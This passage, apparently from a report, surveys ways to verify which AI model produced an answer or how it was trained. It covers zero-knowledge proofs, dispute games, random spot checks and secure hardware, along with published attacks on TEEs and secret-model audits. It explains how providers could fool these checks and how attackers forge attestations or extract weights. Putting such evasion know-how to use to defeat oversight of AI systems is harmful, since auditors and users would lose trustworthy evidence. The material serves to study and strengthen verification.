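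Attestable, which raised $20 million in seed funding according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, claims similar speeds. Infobae puts them at 53 to 77 fragments per second, but outsiders cannot reproduce these figures because the company has not published its code. Allen and colleagues describe Jolt Atlas as a prover for classifiers and small language models, and mention a demonstration in which an AI agent used it to prove how a model had decided whether to authorise a payment. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in 100 seconds and verified the proof in 0.3 seconds.

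### What a provider would have to give up

Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the processor time of ordinary serving, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg measured an overhead of 41 to 50 times compared with Sable's own serving software, and about 90 times compared with a faster standard program. At rental prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 fragments costs 6.4 cents. A TEE does a similar job far more cheaply for users willing to trust the chipmaker.

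A provider could reduce the cost by proving only a sample of its answers. If users or auditors picked one answer in a thousand after the provider had signed them all, the proofs would add roughly 4% to 9% to the cost of serving. If the provider used a cheaper model for 1% of a million answers, its chance of passing all thousand checks would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The provider must not be able to predict which answers will be checked, and a refusal to supply a proof must count as a failure.

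A provider's refusal to prove an answer is evidence of cheating only if an honest provider could prove every answer. An honest provider can do that only if it serves the quantised model that the proof describes, rather than the ordinary version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's team compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the output rankings of its whole-number model. Every reply differed from the model's top-ranked token in at least one position. An exact check would therefore have made all 192 replies look suspicious, although none involved cheating.

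In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next fragment as the original 86% of the time, compared with 96% for a common 8-bit version that isn't designed to be provable. The whole-number version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%. Most users would hardly notice these losses, but a company competing on benchmark scores might. Keeping more digits in the attention scores would recover about a third of the loss in predicting text, but would increase proving time by an estimated 30% for 4,096 fragments and 68% for 16,384.

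The two leading systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices between fragments and the decision to stop. But each proof is 135 megabytes and leaks a little about the weights, so somebody could reconstruct them after about 19,000 proofs. Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of open-weight models, whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, though not the model's architecture, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof checks only one fragment of the reply. FlashProve handles texts of at most 1,024 fragments, assumes that the model always outputs its most likely fragment, and accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. An optional mode checks every fragment, but against a looser standard.

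Mistakes in the software are another risk. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the FlashProve protocol is sound. The fast verifier meant for everyday use is a separate program without that guarantee, although it gave the same result as the verified one on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

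### Settling a dispute in thirty rounds

Optimistic verification avoids the work of producing a proof as long as nobody objects. Suppose a provider ran a program of 2³⁰ steps, a little over a billion, and a challenger who ran the same program got a different answer. Both can hash the program's entire memory at any step. Their hashes match at step 0, because both runs started with the same weights and input, and differ at step 2³⁰.

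A smart contract now requires both parties to submit their hash at step 2²⁹, the halfway point. If the hashes match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The contract then repeats the comparison at the middle of that half. Each round halves the number of steps between a matching state and a differing one, so after 30 rounds a single step remains. The parties reveal the few values that this step reads, with Merkle proofs that the values belong to the state both accept. The contract executes the step and takes the deposit of whichever party was wrong.

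The whole dispute requires only 30 hashes from each side, less than a kilobyte. But if each party has an hour to respond in every round, the dispute may last more than a day, and even an undisputed answer isn't final until the deadline for objections passes. This delay is tolerable for settling a payment but not for a conversation with a chatbot, where the user has to act on the answer before it is final and hope for compensation later if it is wrong.

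The scheme also has a problem with incentives. Suppose checking an answer costs one cent and catching a false one earns $100. Checking is then profitable only if more than one answer in 10,000 is false. If the threat of punishment stops all cheating, the checkers lose money and quit, which makes cheating safe again. A network can instead pay for checks whether or not they find anything. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a design in which the provider commits to the model's intermediate values, a verifiable lottery picks unpredictable positions, and verifiers recompute only those. If a verifier finds a mismatch, the dispute can escalate to a zero-knowledge proof.

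Optimistic verification requires checkers to read the model's weights and the user's input, so it suits open-weight models on public networks much better than secret models used for private conversations.

### Why two correct runs can give different results

The halving procedure assumes that two honest runs produce identical hashes. Neural networks usually violate this assumption, because processors store fractions in floating-point formats that keep only a limited number of digits. In bfloat16, a common format for AI, the only whole numbers available between 256 and 512 are the even ones. If a processor rounds after each addition, the sum of 256, 1 and 1 depends on the order:

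(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In the first line, the format cannot represent 257, so the standard rule rounds it to 256 both times. A graphics processor splits long sums among many units working at once, and the split can depend on the chip, the software and how many other users' requests it is handling. The resulting differences are usually tiny. But when two fragments are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then builds on different text. Hashes make this problem worse, because a difference in the last digit of one number changes the whole hash.

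One remedy is to fix the order of operations. Verde, a system for settling disputes about machine learning, does this so that honest runs match exactly, even on different processors. Operators then have to use special routines instead of the fastest ones for their hardware. Even with a fixed order, Verde works only if at least one honest party also runs the computation to check it, as Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next*.

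TAO instead lets operators keep their usual software and accepts results that fall within a tolerance. Mathematicians have long known how large rounding errors can get. For a sum of *n* numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, added in any order, the computed result differs from the true one by at most

(*n* − 1) × *u* × (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|)

where *u* is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 1/256 for bfloat16. For 256 + 1 + 1 the bound is 2 × 258/256, or about 2.02, and the first calculation above was off by 2. A referee who uses this bound would accept both 256 and 258 and reject 261.

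Real sums have thousands of terms, and their errors rarely come close to the worst case, so a worst-case bound is usually much wider than honest errors require. A dishonest provider can hide small changes within it. A referee can use a narrower limit based on measurements of real processors, but an unusual honest run might then exceed that limit.

Song's own design illustrates both risks. It also uses tolerances, but the provider proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen parts of an ordinary floating-point run stayed within them. In calibration tests on five models, no honest result fell outside the limits in 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication. However, a provider could skip the parts of attention that hardly affect the output. If it knew exactly which parts those were, it could save 12–15% of the computation on texts of about 4,000 fragments and 34–55% on texts of 16,000 to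 32,000, while staying within the tolerances. Recording one more quantity per attention step reduced these savings to 6–8% and 19–37%. The figures are upper limits, because a real provider would not have perfect knowledge, but they show that tolerances allow more cheating as texts get longer.

### Checking a few values at random

Statistical proofs avoid nearly all of the computational overhead of proving a result, but they don't provide certainty. In the procedure Allen and colleagues describe, the provider commits once to the weights and, for every answer, to the activations (the intermediate values at each unit of the network). The verifier then picks a random unit in the last layer and follows a path back to the input. At each layer, the provider reveals the committed activations and weights involved, and the verifier checks whether they produce the claimed value.

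*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* tested such a protocol on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, and the verifier took 12.4 milliseconds to check a path. The proof was about 1.7 megabytes after compression, or about twice that if the verifier has only a commitment to the weights. zkLLM's proof for the same model is 183 kilobytes but takes more than six minutes to construct.

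The protocol is good at catching a provider that runs a different model, such as a smaller one or one with its safety training removed. It relies on the observation that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations throughout the network. A provider that ran the wrong model and committed to its activations honestly would fail the check at almost any point the verifier chose, because the opened weights would not produce the opened values.

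A provider willing to falsify activations is harder to catch. Suppose it runs the right model but falsifies one of the 4,096 activations in a middle layer, then calculates everything after that layer correctly from the false value. The answer may change, yet only one unit in the network is inconsistent. A random path that visits one unit per layer has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it, and a thousand such paths would find it only about 22% of the time. Allen and colleagues call security against such a provider an open research problem. Until someone solves it, statistical proofs are better at catching providers who want to save money than those who want to change particular answers.

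Other checks that need little computation compare a fingerprint of the activations with one from a second run, or reuse the original run's random seed to repeat its random choices. *DiFR* is one of these checks, which also have to tolerate rounding differences. Song points out that they work only for a verifier who has the weights, the full input and the seed, whereas customers of a closed model have only part of the input.

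Song's design tries to combine random checks with protection against invented values. If a fraction σ of the computation is false and the verifier checks *k* random parts, the provider escapes with a probability of

(1 − σ)ᵏ

The provider derives the random choices from a hash of its own commitments, so it can change something trivial and try again until it likes the selection. With a threshold of half the computation (σ = 0.5) and *k* = 105 checks, its chance of escaping detection is 2⁻¹⁰⁵ in a single attempt and still only about 2⁻⁴¹ over 2⁶⁴ attempts. But the guarantee does not cover a provider that falsifies slightly less than half of the computation. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 checks instead of 105, which makes a proof about 6.6 times as much work. The design comes from a single independent researcher. In one of the main tests, the prover needed 450 seconds of processor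 time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of inference shows that the committed weights produced an answer, but not where those weights came from. Enforcing a vote on how to train a model therefore requires a separate proof of training. The trainer would commit to the data, the starting weights and the random choices, and then prove every training step, one batch of examples at a time. Each new proof also has to show that the previous one is valid, so that a verifier can check only the last proof instead of thousands.

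Allen and colleagues trace work on proofs of training from Garg and colleagues, who defined them and measured which parts of training account for most of the overhead, to Kaizen, which improved the method for combining proofs of successive steps. They regard training as substantially harder to prove than inference because it takes far more computation, each step depends on all earlier ones, and training tolerates quantisation less well. ZkAudit builds on a proof of training to answer auditors' later questions about the data and the model.

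The largest model in this line of work has 13 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* reports that proving takes 131 seconds for this model and 16 seconds for one a hundred times smaller. These times are for a challenge of 512 text fragments, while the training text for a large model can contain trillions. At the same rate, proving one trillion fragments for the 13-billion-weight model would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware.

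A more generous estimate uses Sable's speed. For four texts of 4,096 fragments, Sable proved about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in 253 seconds, or 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP per second on one graphics processor. If a frontier training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure, proving it at that speed would occupy 100,000 such processors for seven and a half years and cost more than $16 billion at the rental price that Solberg uses. Even this estimate assumes that an operation in training is no harder to prove than one in inference, and that trainers could do all their arithmetic in whole numbers.

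Re-running only parts of the training takes much less computation. In proof-of-learning, which Lui and colleagues list as the security method of the computing network Gensyn, the trainer saves checkpoints during training and gives them to a verifier with the training data. The verifier picks some intervals, trains from one checkpoint to the next, and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, repeating 1% of the intervals takes 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the computation needed to train a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens.

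Because of rounding, the verifier has to tolerate small differences between its re-run and the recorded checkpoints, and published attacks exploit this tolerance. A thief who has copied a finished model can invent a training history for it by choosing random starting weights, drawing a straight line from them to the stolen weights, and placing checkpoints along the line. If the tolerance is *d* and the line has length *D*, about *D*/*d* checkpoints are enough to keep each jump within the tolerance. The thief also alters the supposed training examples so that they hardly change the weights, which makes the verifier's re-run end near the next checkpoint. The forgery can take much less computation than honest training.

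Proof-of-training-data adds a test for invented checkpoints. Models tend to do better on examples they have just seen than on similar ones they have not, so a verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows traces of the batch supposedly used just before it. Invented checkpoints would lack these traces. The test provides statistical evidence rather than proof, and a small amount of undisclosed data may leave traces too faint to detect.

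Another approach is to have several participants compute the same training step and accept only results that lie close together. Large deviations are unprofitable because participants aren't paid for them. Allen and colleagues report that researchers have tried this on small networks, but warn that two sets of weights can be close together and still behave differently. A participant could therefore look for weights that pass the comparison but give wrong answers to particular inputs.

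## Secure hardware: how it vouches for a computation, and how it has been broken

A trusted execution environment lets a user check which program handles a request without anyone repeating the computation or constructing a proof. A well-configured system loses only a few per cent of its speed, a tiny fraction of the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof. But the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone who can physically reach the machine. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken into protected servers with equipment costing $50 to $1,000.

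### From start-up to signed report

A hospital that wants to run a language model on a rented server to analyse patient records may worry about the cloud company's staff or hackers in the company's systems. It can ask for a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. Attestation gives the hospital evidence that this protection is on and that the machine is running the expected program.

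The evidence begins with a measured boot, in which the system hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a special register. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe how this works in TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Software can extend a register but cannot overwrite it:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the software)

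One measurement covers the virtual machine's initial state, and four registers can record what loads afterwards, such as the core of the operating system and the applications. If somebody loads a modified operating system, the register that records it will hold a different value, and no later program can restore the expected one.

The processor then needs to sign these values with a key that the cloud company cannot reach. Each Intel chip derives a key from its own secret and the version of its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Intel issues a certificate for this key. A small Intel program in protected memory creates another key to sign reports, and the chip's key certifies that key. The hospital can therefore follow a chain of signatures from the report back to Intel.

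The report contains the measurements, the firmware version, the security settings and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can set. The hospital sends a new random number, and the virtual machine fills those bytes with a hash of this number and its public encryption key. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report, and the key lets the hospital encrypt its records so that only that virtual machine can read them.

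A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip produced the report. To find out what the measurements mean, the hospital compiles the published source code, calculates the expected hashes, and compares them with those in the report. This works only if every component is open source and compiling the same code always produces the same file. Rezabek and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure cloud long failed to meet the first condition, because one layer of software inside its confidential virtual machines was not open source.

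If everything matches, the hospital sends its records. A model's owner can protect the weights in the same way, by uploading them encrypted and releasing the decryption key only after the check. An auditor could also test a model this way while its owner keeps it secret. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the check usually happens once, at start-up, and does not delay individual answers.

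*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's counterpart to TDX, states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." If the hospital's program has a bug that copies patient records into an unprotected file, its attestation will still be valid.

### Joining a processor and a graphics processor

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so protecting only the main processor would achieve little. Chutes, a company that runs AI on independently owned machines, points out that the host could still read the weights, inputs and intermediate results in the graphics processor's memory.

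NVIDIA's recent graphics processors can join the protected area. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each one during manufacture, and the chip never reveals that key to any software. When the machine starts, the graphics processor enters a confidential mode and signs a report on its own state. A verification service, also run by NVIDIA, checks this report and the one from the Intel or AMD processor against a list of known good values.

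According to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the graphics processor releases its session keys once the reports have passed, and the two chips then encrypt all traffic between them. In a server with several graphics processors, the processors also encrypt traffic among themselves. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems can join up to eight graphics processors this way.

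The user now depends on two manufacturers, because a false report from either the main processor or the graphics processor is enough to undermine the result.

### How much speed the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared protected and unprotected runs on one server with eight B200 graphics processors. Within each comparison, they changed only the protection, keeping the same disks, model and chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), an independent benchmark of an older chip, found larger performance losses than Asad and Grunseid did in their best results.

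| Graphics processors | Task and software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Inference, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | Inference, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | Inference, tuned software | About 3% |
| One B200 | Inference, standard software | 34–39% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| One H100 | Inference, two models | 17.7% and 21.1% |

The calculations hardly slow down. Most of the loss comes from communication, and part of it depends on how the software divides its work. Each time the main processor hands the graphics processor a task, encrypting the command adds about 12 microseconds. One widely used inference program issued about 185 commands for every step of a reply, adding roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without protection. This cut throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 word fragments per second. Software that bundles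 the commands avoids most of this loss, and serving more users at once spreads it over more answers.

The slowdown from encrypting traffic between graphics processors is harder to avoid. Encryption reduces the capacity of these connections by 10–18%, and training has a higher overhead because it uses them constantly. For inference, the overhead is smaller when replies are longer. With eight processors, it was about 14% for replies of 256 tokens but only a few per cent for replies of 2,048.

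NVIDIA's figure for inference, up to 98% of normal performance, is a best case. The H100 results fall between the tuned and untuned figures for the B200, so an operator cannot count on losing only 2% without testing its own setup. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its effect on performance. They tested a single server, so their training figure does not apply to computers that exchange results over the internet.

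### What users of private AI services can check

Large companies already use attestation to reassure their customers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for its servers and records its measurements in a public log that it can add to but not alter, like the certificate logs that browsers rely on. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements appear in the log, and outside researchers can download the software and search it for flaws. In Google's Private AI Compute, which followed in November 2025, the user's device also checks an attestation before sending anything, and Gemini models run on Google's own AI chips. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference that would protect both the user's text and the model's weights.

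Such services protect users better than a privacy policy does, because an employee who secretly installed a program to copy requests would change the measurements. They offer weaker protection against the company itself, because Apple and Google design the chips, write the software and run the data centres. A user who distrusts the whole company has no independent party to vouch for the hardware.

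A device must also verify that it is connected to the server that produced the attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None reliably prevented an attacker from showing the user a legitimate server's attestation while the user encrypted data to a malicious machine. The flaw affected Private Processing, the system Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp, and received a high severity rating.

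Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that including the server's own certificate in the attestation narrows the danger, because an attacker would then need a private key from inside the protected area. Getting that key usually requires a physical attack, so how reassuring this is depends on how hard physical attacks are.

### Physical attacks since 2025

A processor has little memory of its own, so it encrypts most data and stores it on separate memory modules. In 2025 and 2026, four research projects broke this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the computer. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory and DDR5 is the current one. SGX is an Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines.

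| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment | Memory | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them NVIDIA's confidential computing |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

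The prices for Battering RAM and WireTap come from The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, also puts that attack's cost at less than 50 euros. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, stresses that TEE.fail works on the newest processors, unlike the two earlier attacks. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which the machine's owner already has but a hacker would have to break in to get.

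The most damaging attacks steal a key that signs attestations. Whoever has this key can sign a report for any program, including one running on an unprotected computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the TEE.fail researchers forged a report with meaningless measurements, which still passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. According to SecurityWeek, stolen processor keys also let an attacker defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without protection. The attacker does not need the key inside the graphics processor, because the combined check also relies on the main processor.

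The DDRop attack works because these systems never guaranteed that data read from memory is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, where the processor can tell only that an entry is in the right code. On TDX, the researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory and forged an attestation for a machine of their own. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that they could restore the original data afterwards, so that the victim showed no sign of tampering. The effect on AMD's processors is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

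An attacker needs only one short visit to install the DDRop board and can do everything else through software. A locked server room therefore protects the machine only if no attacker ever gets in and none reached the machine on its way from the factory.

### The manufacturers' answer

Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such attacks fall outside the protection it promises. It pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had stated the limits of its memory encryption, and it declined to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the newer processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* likewise announces no countermeasures against a physical attack that De Meulemeester and others reported. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, which a simple software update cannot fix.

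AMD and Intel do offer some protection against physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates for a flaw that requires physical access, even though AMD considers it out of scope. Current AMD firmware also checks for one kind of memory manipulation at start-up and reports the result in the attestation. Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on its newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that attackers could still forge the attestation of their own virtual machines with this mode on.

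The manufacturers are right that they never promised to withstand physical attacks, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) confirms that confidential computing has always excluded them from its stated limits. But many customers buy the technology to protect themselves from the cloud company, whose technicians work next to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues name dishonest employees, tampering during delivery and orders from law enforcement as ways an attacker could get access. Excluding physical attacks removes much of the protection the technology seemed to offer customers worried about any of these.

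### Attacks that need only software

Several attacks on AMD's processors in 2026 did not require physical access to the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that lets a malicious host read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine or forge valid attestation reports. The host must control both the software that manages virtual machines and the server's basic start-up software, as a cloud company normally does. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reports that a second attack, Skyfall, can read protected data without control of the start-up software. Researchers demonstrated both attacks in laboratory tests.

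*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on EPYC Milan, the first AMD chips with SEV-SNP. AMD designed the signing keys to change with each firmware version, so that a verifier can reject a server whose firmware has a known flaw. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives these keys, again through software alone. Anyone with that secret could sign reports as if the chip had the latest firmware, so an attestation of up-to-date firmware from such a chip no longer shows that its owner has installed the fixes.

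Software attacks break protections that manufacturers promise, since SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out whoever operates the server. The flaws they exploit are often easier to fix, because many are in firmware that the manufacturer can replace. A user who checks an attestation therefore has to follow security announcements and decide which firmware versions and chips to accept.

### When the machine belongs to a stranger

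Blockchain networks have more reason than cloud customers to worry about physical attacks, because many of them use TEEs to let strangers contribute machines. Allen and colleagues report that block builders already use trusted computing to assemble nearly half of all blocks on Ethereum. Chutes uses the same approach to run AI on independent operators' machines. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) propose using TDX to make such machines safe for AI work.

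In these networks, the person with physical access to the hardware may be the one it is meant to keep out. The operator can open the case at home, unobserved, and take as long as necessary. Flashbots, a company that develops infrastructure for building Ethereum blocks, explains in a post that a server in an uncontrolled basement can produce a valid attestation, because the attestation does not record where the processor is.

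WireTap showed how this could affect four networks: Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE. Depending on the network, an attacker could read confidential transactions or claim undeserved rewards. The researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret seed that its protected machines share. On Crust, which pays people to store files, an attacker could fake the proof that a file was still stored, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail later worked against a test installation of BuilderNet, Flashbots' network for building Ethereum blocks in TEEs.

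Secret Labs, which develops Secret Network, responded to TEE.fail by announcing that no data or funds were at risk and that operators did not need to do anything. Flashbots is working on a system that would admit only machines that can prove they are in approved data centres. The WireTap paper recommends that networks stop letting arbitrary parties add trusted machines.

Deposits do little to solve the problem, because they deter cheating only if there is a fair chance of detection. An attestation forged with a stolen key looks the same as an honest one, so checking attestations will almost never catch the operator who forged it. If the network recomputes one answer in a hundred, it can still catch an operator who gives false answers, but not one who returns correct answers and keeps a copy of the users' questions.

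Model weights are especially exposed. A company that sends a secret model to a thousand strangers' machines loses the secret as soon as one owner extracts it, and no later penalty can undo this. The equipment for an attack can be bought for $159, so an attack would be profitable even if the weights were worth only a few hundred dollars. Strangers' machines are therefore better suited to open-weight models and public data, because there are no secrets to steal and anyone can check the results.

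### A few companies behind every report

Even with perfect security against physical attacks, a network of TEEs would still depend on the companies that certify the chips. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP*, users have to trust that AMD built no backdoors into its chips, keeps its root keys safe, distributes genuine certificates and has no exploitable flaws in its firmware. Other manufacturers' chips require similar trust.

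According to Sakurai, the manufacturer knows either the key that signs a chip's reports or the secret from which the chip derives that key. The manufacturer could therefore sign false reports, and a government could try to force it to. The manufacturer could also stop issuing certificates for the chips of a particular country or customer. The members of a DAO cannot overrule such a decision, however they distribute their votes.

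Few companies supply this hardware. A user who wants to run a large model on ordinary server hardware normally combines an NVIDIA graphics processor with an Intel or AMD processor. Arm has designed a comparable technology, but Sakurai could test it only in an emulator because no commercial hardware was available. A network with 10,000 owners in a hundred countries would therefore rely on two or three American companies for every attestation. Patidar and colleagues criticise the dominance of centralised cloud companies, but their design replaces reliance on a cloud company with reliance on Intel, which employs two of them.

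This dependence is narrower than dependence on a single AI company. Intel does not choose the model, set the terms of use or see users' questions in the normal course of business. But anyone who wants to keep a few companies or a single state from controlling AI has to count the chipmakers among those companies.

### Checking where the machine is

The most developed remedy is to prove who operates a machine. Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's attestation with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component for which the cloud company issues a certificate. The user can then check that a virtual machine is running in that company's data centre. They argue that a cloud company would lose far more from damage to its reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This argument does not apply to anonymous operators, who have no reputation to lose.

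Sakurai's TEE Anchor needs no additional component. Every processor has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate. An organisation signs a list of its own machines' identifiers, and the user checks that the processor's identifier is on the list. If an attacker steals a signing key from a server at home, the manufacturer's certificate still ties the key to that server, so the forged attestation fails the check. In Sakurai's tests, the check took about 5 milliseconds.

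Sakurai also compares the main alternatives.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD processors only, and apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| The scheme of Rezabek and colleagues | The cloud company | Needs an additional component, which takes 300–550 milliseconds to supply its evidence |
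| TEE Anchor | Any organisation the user trusts | The user has to trust that organisation's physical security |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registration requires costly evidence, such as visits by witnesses |

All of these schemes make it harder for a stranger to pass off a machine in a basement as one in a guarded data centre, but they do not protect against a dishonest technician inside that data centre, a board installed before delivery or a court order. They also do not prevent an attack like Mior, which the host can carry out without touching the server.

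Location checks also limit who can take part. If a network admits only approved data centres, people with a few graphics processors at home will rarely qualify, and the network has to decide who does the approving. The Proof of Cloud Alliance shares that role among several organisations, while TEE Anchor lets each user choose whom to trust. In both cases the operators are no longer anonymous, and users are likely to end up relying on many of the same large cloud companies that decentralised AI was meant to avoid.

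### Several manufacturers, new memory protection and open designs

A network could reduce its dependence on one manufacturer by running each request on both an Intel and an AMD machine and accepting only answers that match, allowing for rounding differences. If each machine has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the other, the chance that both are is 1%. This protects the integrity of the answer but weakens privacy. Both machines process the user's data, so the chance that at least one leaks it rises from 10% to 19%.

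The assumption of independence is also doubtful. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD processors, and an operator who owns both machines can attack both. A network would have to choose machines with different owners. To protect confidentiality as well, it would have to split the data so that neither machine can read it alone, as in secure multi-party computation. This makes the work much slower.

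Better memory protection would address the weakness directly. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, which, according to Sakurai, made it resistant to this kind of attack. Intel discontinued it partly because it slowed the processor. Server processors have far more memory to protect, and fixing them would require changing the encryption circuits. As of 2026, Sakurai therefore considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware solution.

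Open hardware, meaning chips whose designs anyone can inspect, would make it harder for a manufacturer to hide a backdoor. Several factories could produce the same design, so no single company would control the supply. Users would still need evidence that the chip in a distant server matches the published design, normally a certificate from the factory. An open design would not by itself stop an interposer, because the board intercepts data after it leaves the processor.

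## Trials of audits that keep the model secret

Proofs and attestations can show which model produced an answer, but somebody still has to test whether that model is safe. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it in private. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally sends questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. If those questions end up in training data, even by accident, the next model may score well only because it was trained on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers treat their weights as trade secrets and fear that leaked weights could be misused.

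*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that gives evaluators reason to worry. Xu and colleagues found strong signs of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. Singh and colleagues found that one leading developer had tried 27 private versions on a public ranking and published the best. Contracts and promises not to store the questions help, but the evaluator still has to trust that nobody at the company makes a mistake. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading closed model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

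### Questions about hidden training data

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, tried to resolve the conflict with zero-knowledge proofs. In their system, ZkAudit, the developer first publishes a commitment to every training example. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the examples in training, so that a dishonest trainer can't plant hidden behaviour by choosing the order. The developer then proves each update of the weights and publishes a commitment to the final ones.

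After that, an auditor can send any program *F*. The developer runs *F*, publishes the output, and proves that it used the data and weights it had committed to. Anyone can check the proof in about 10 milliseconds without seeing the data or weights. Multi-party computation could also hide the data, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even an eight-layer image network that way, with protection against cheating, might require up to 5 petabytes of traffic and $450,000 in network fees.

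They tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and on a small model that recommends films.

| Auditor's question | Material | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film suspiciously low? (within 5 percentage points) | 600 sampled comparisons | $0.42 |
| The same question, within 1 point | 14,979 sampled comparisons | $10.59 |
| Do any training images resemble a rights holder's picture? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
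| How would recommendations change if the training had been different? | About 900,000 film ratings | $8,456 |

The first two prices show how the cost of an audit rises with its precision. To estimate a film's position to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, the auditor needs

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. The published sample sizes match δ = 10%. Making the estimate five times as precise takes 25 times as many samples and costs about 25 times as much.

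The image audit compares features that a program extracts from each picture, so it can detect some copies that a list of hashes would miss, such as a slightly cropped photograph.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that their most expensive audit costs 0.07% of the average financial audit of a large American company. This comparison is too favourable, because their recommender is tiny and such a company might run models many thousands of times larger. They trained the models in full but estimated the cost of proving the training without constructing every proof. Proving a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds for the full-size classifier, depending on the numerical precision. They did not test a language model.

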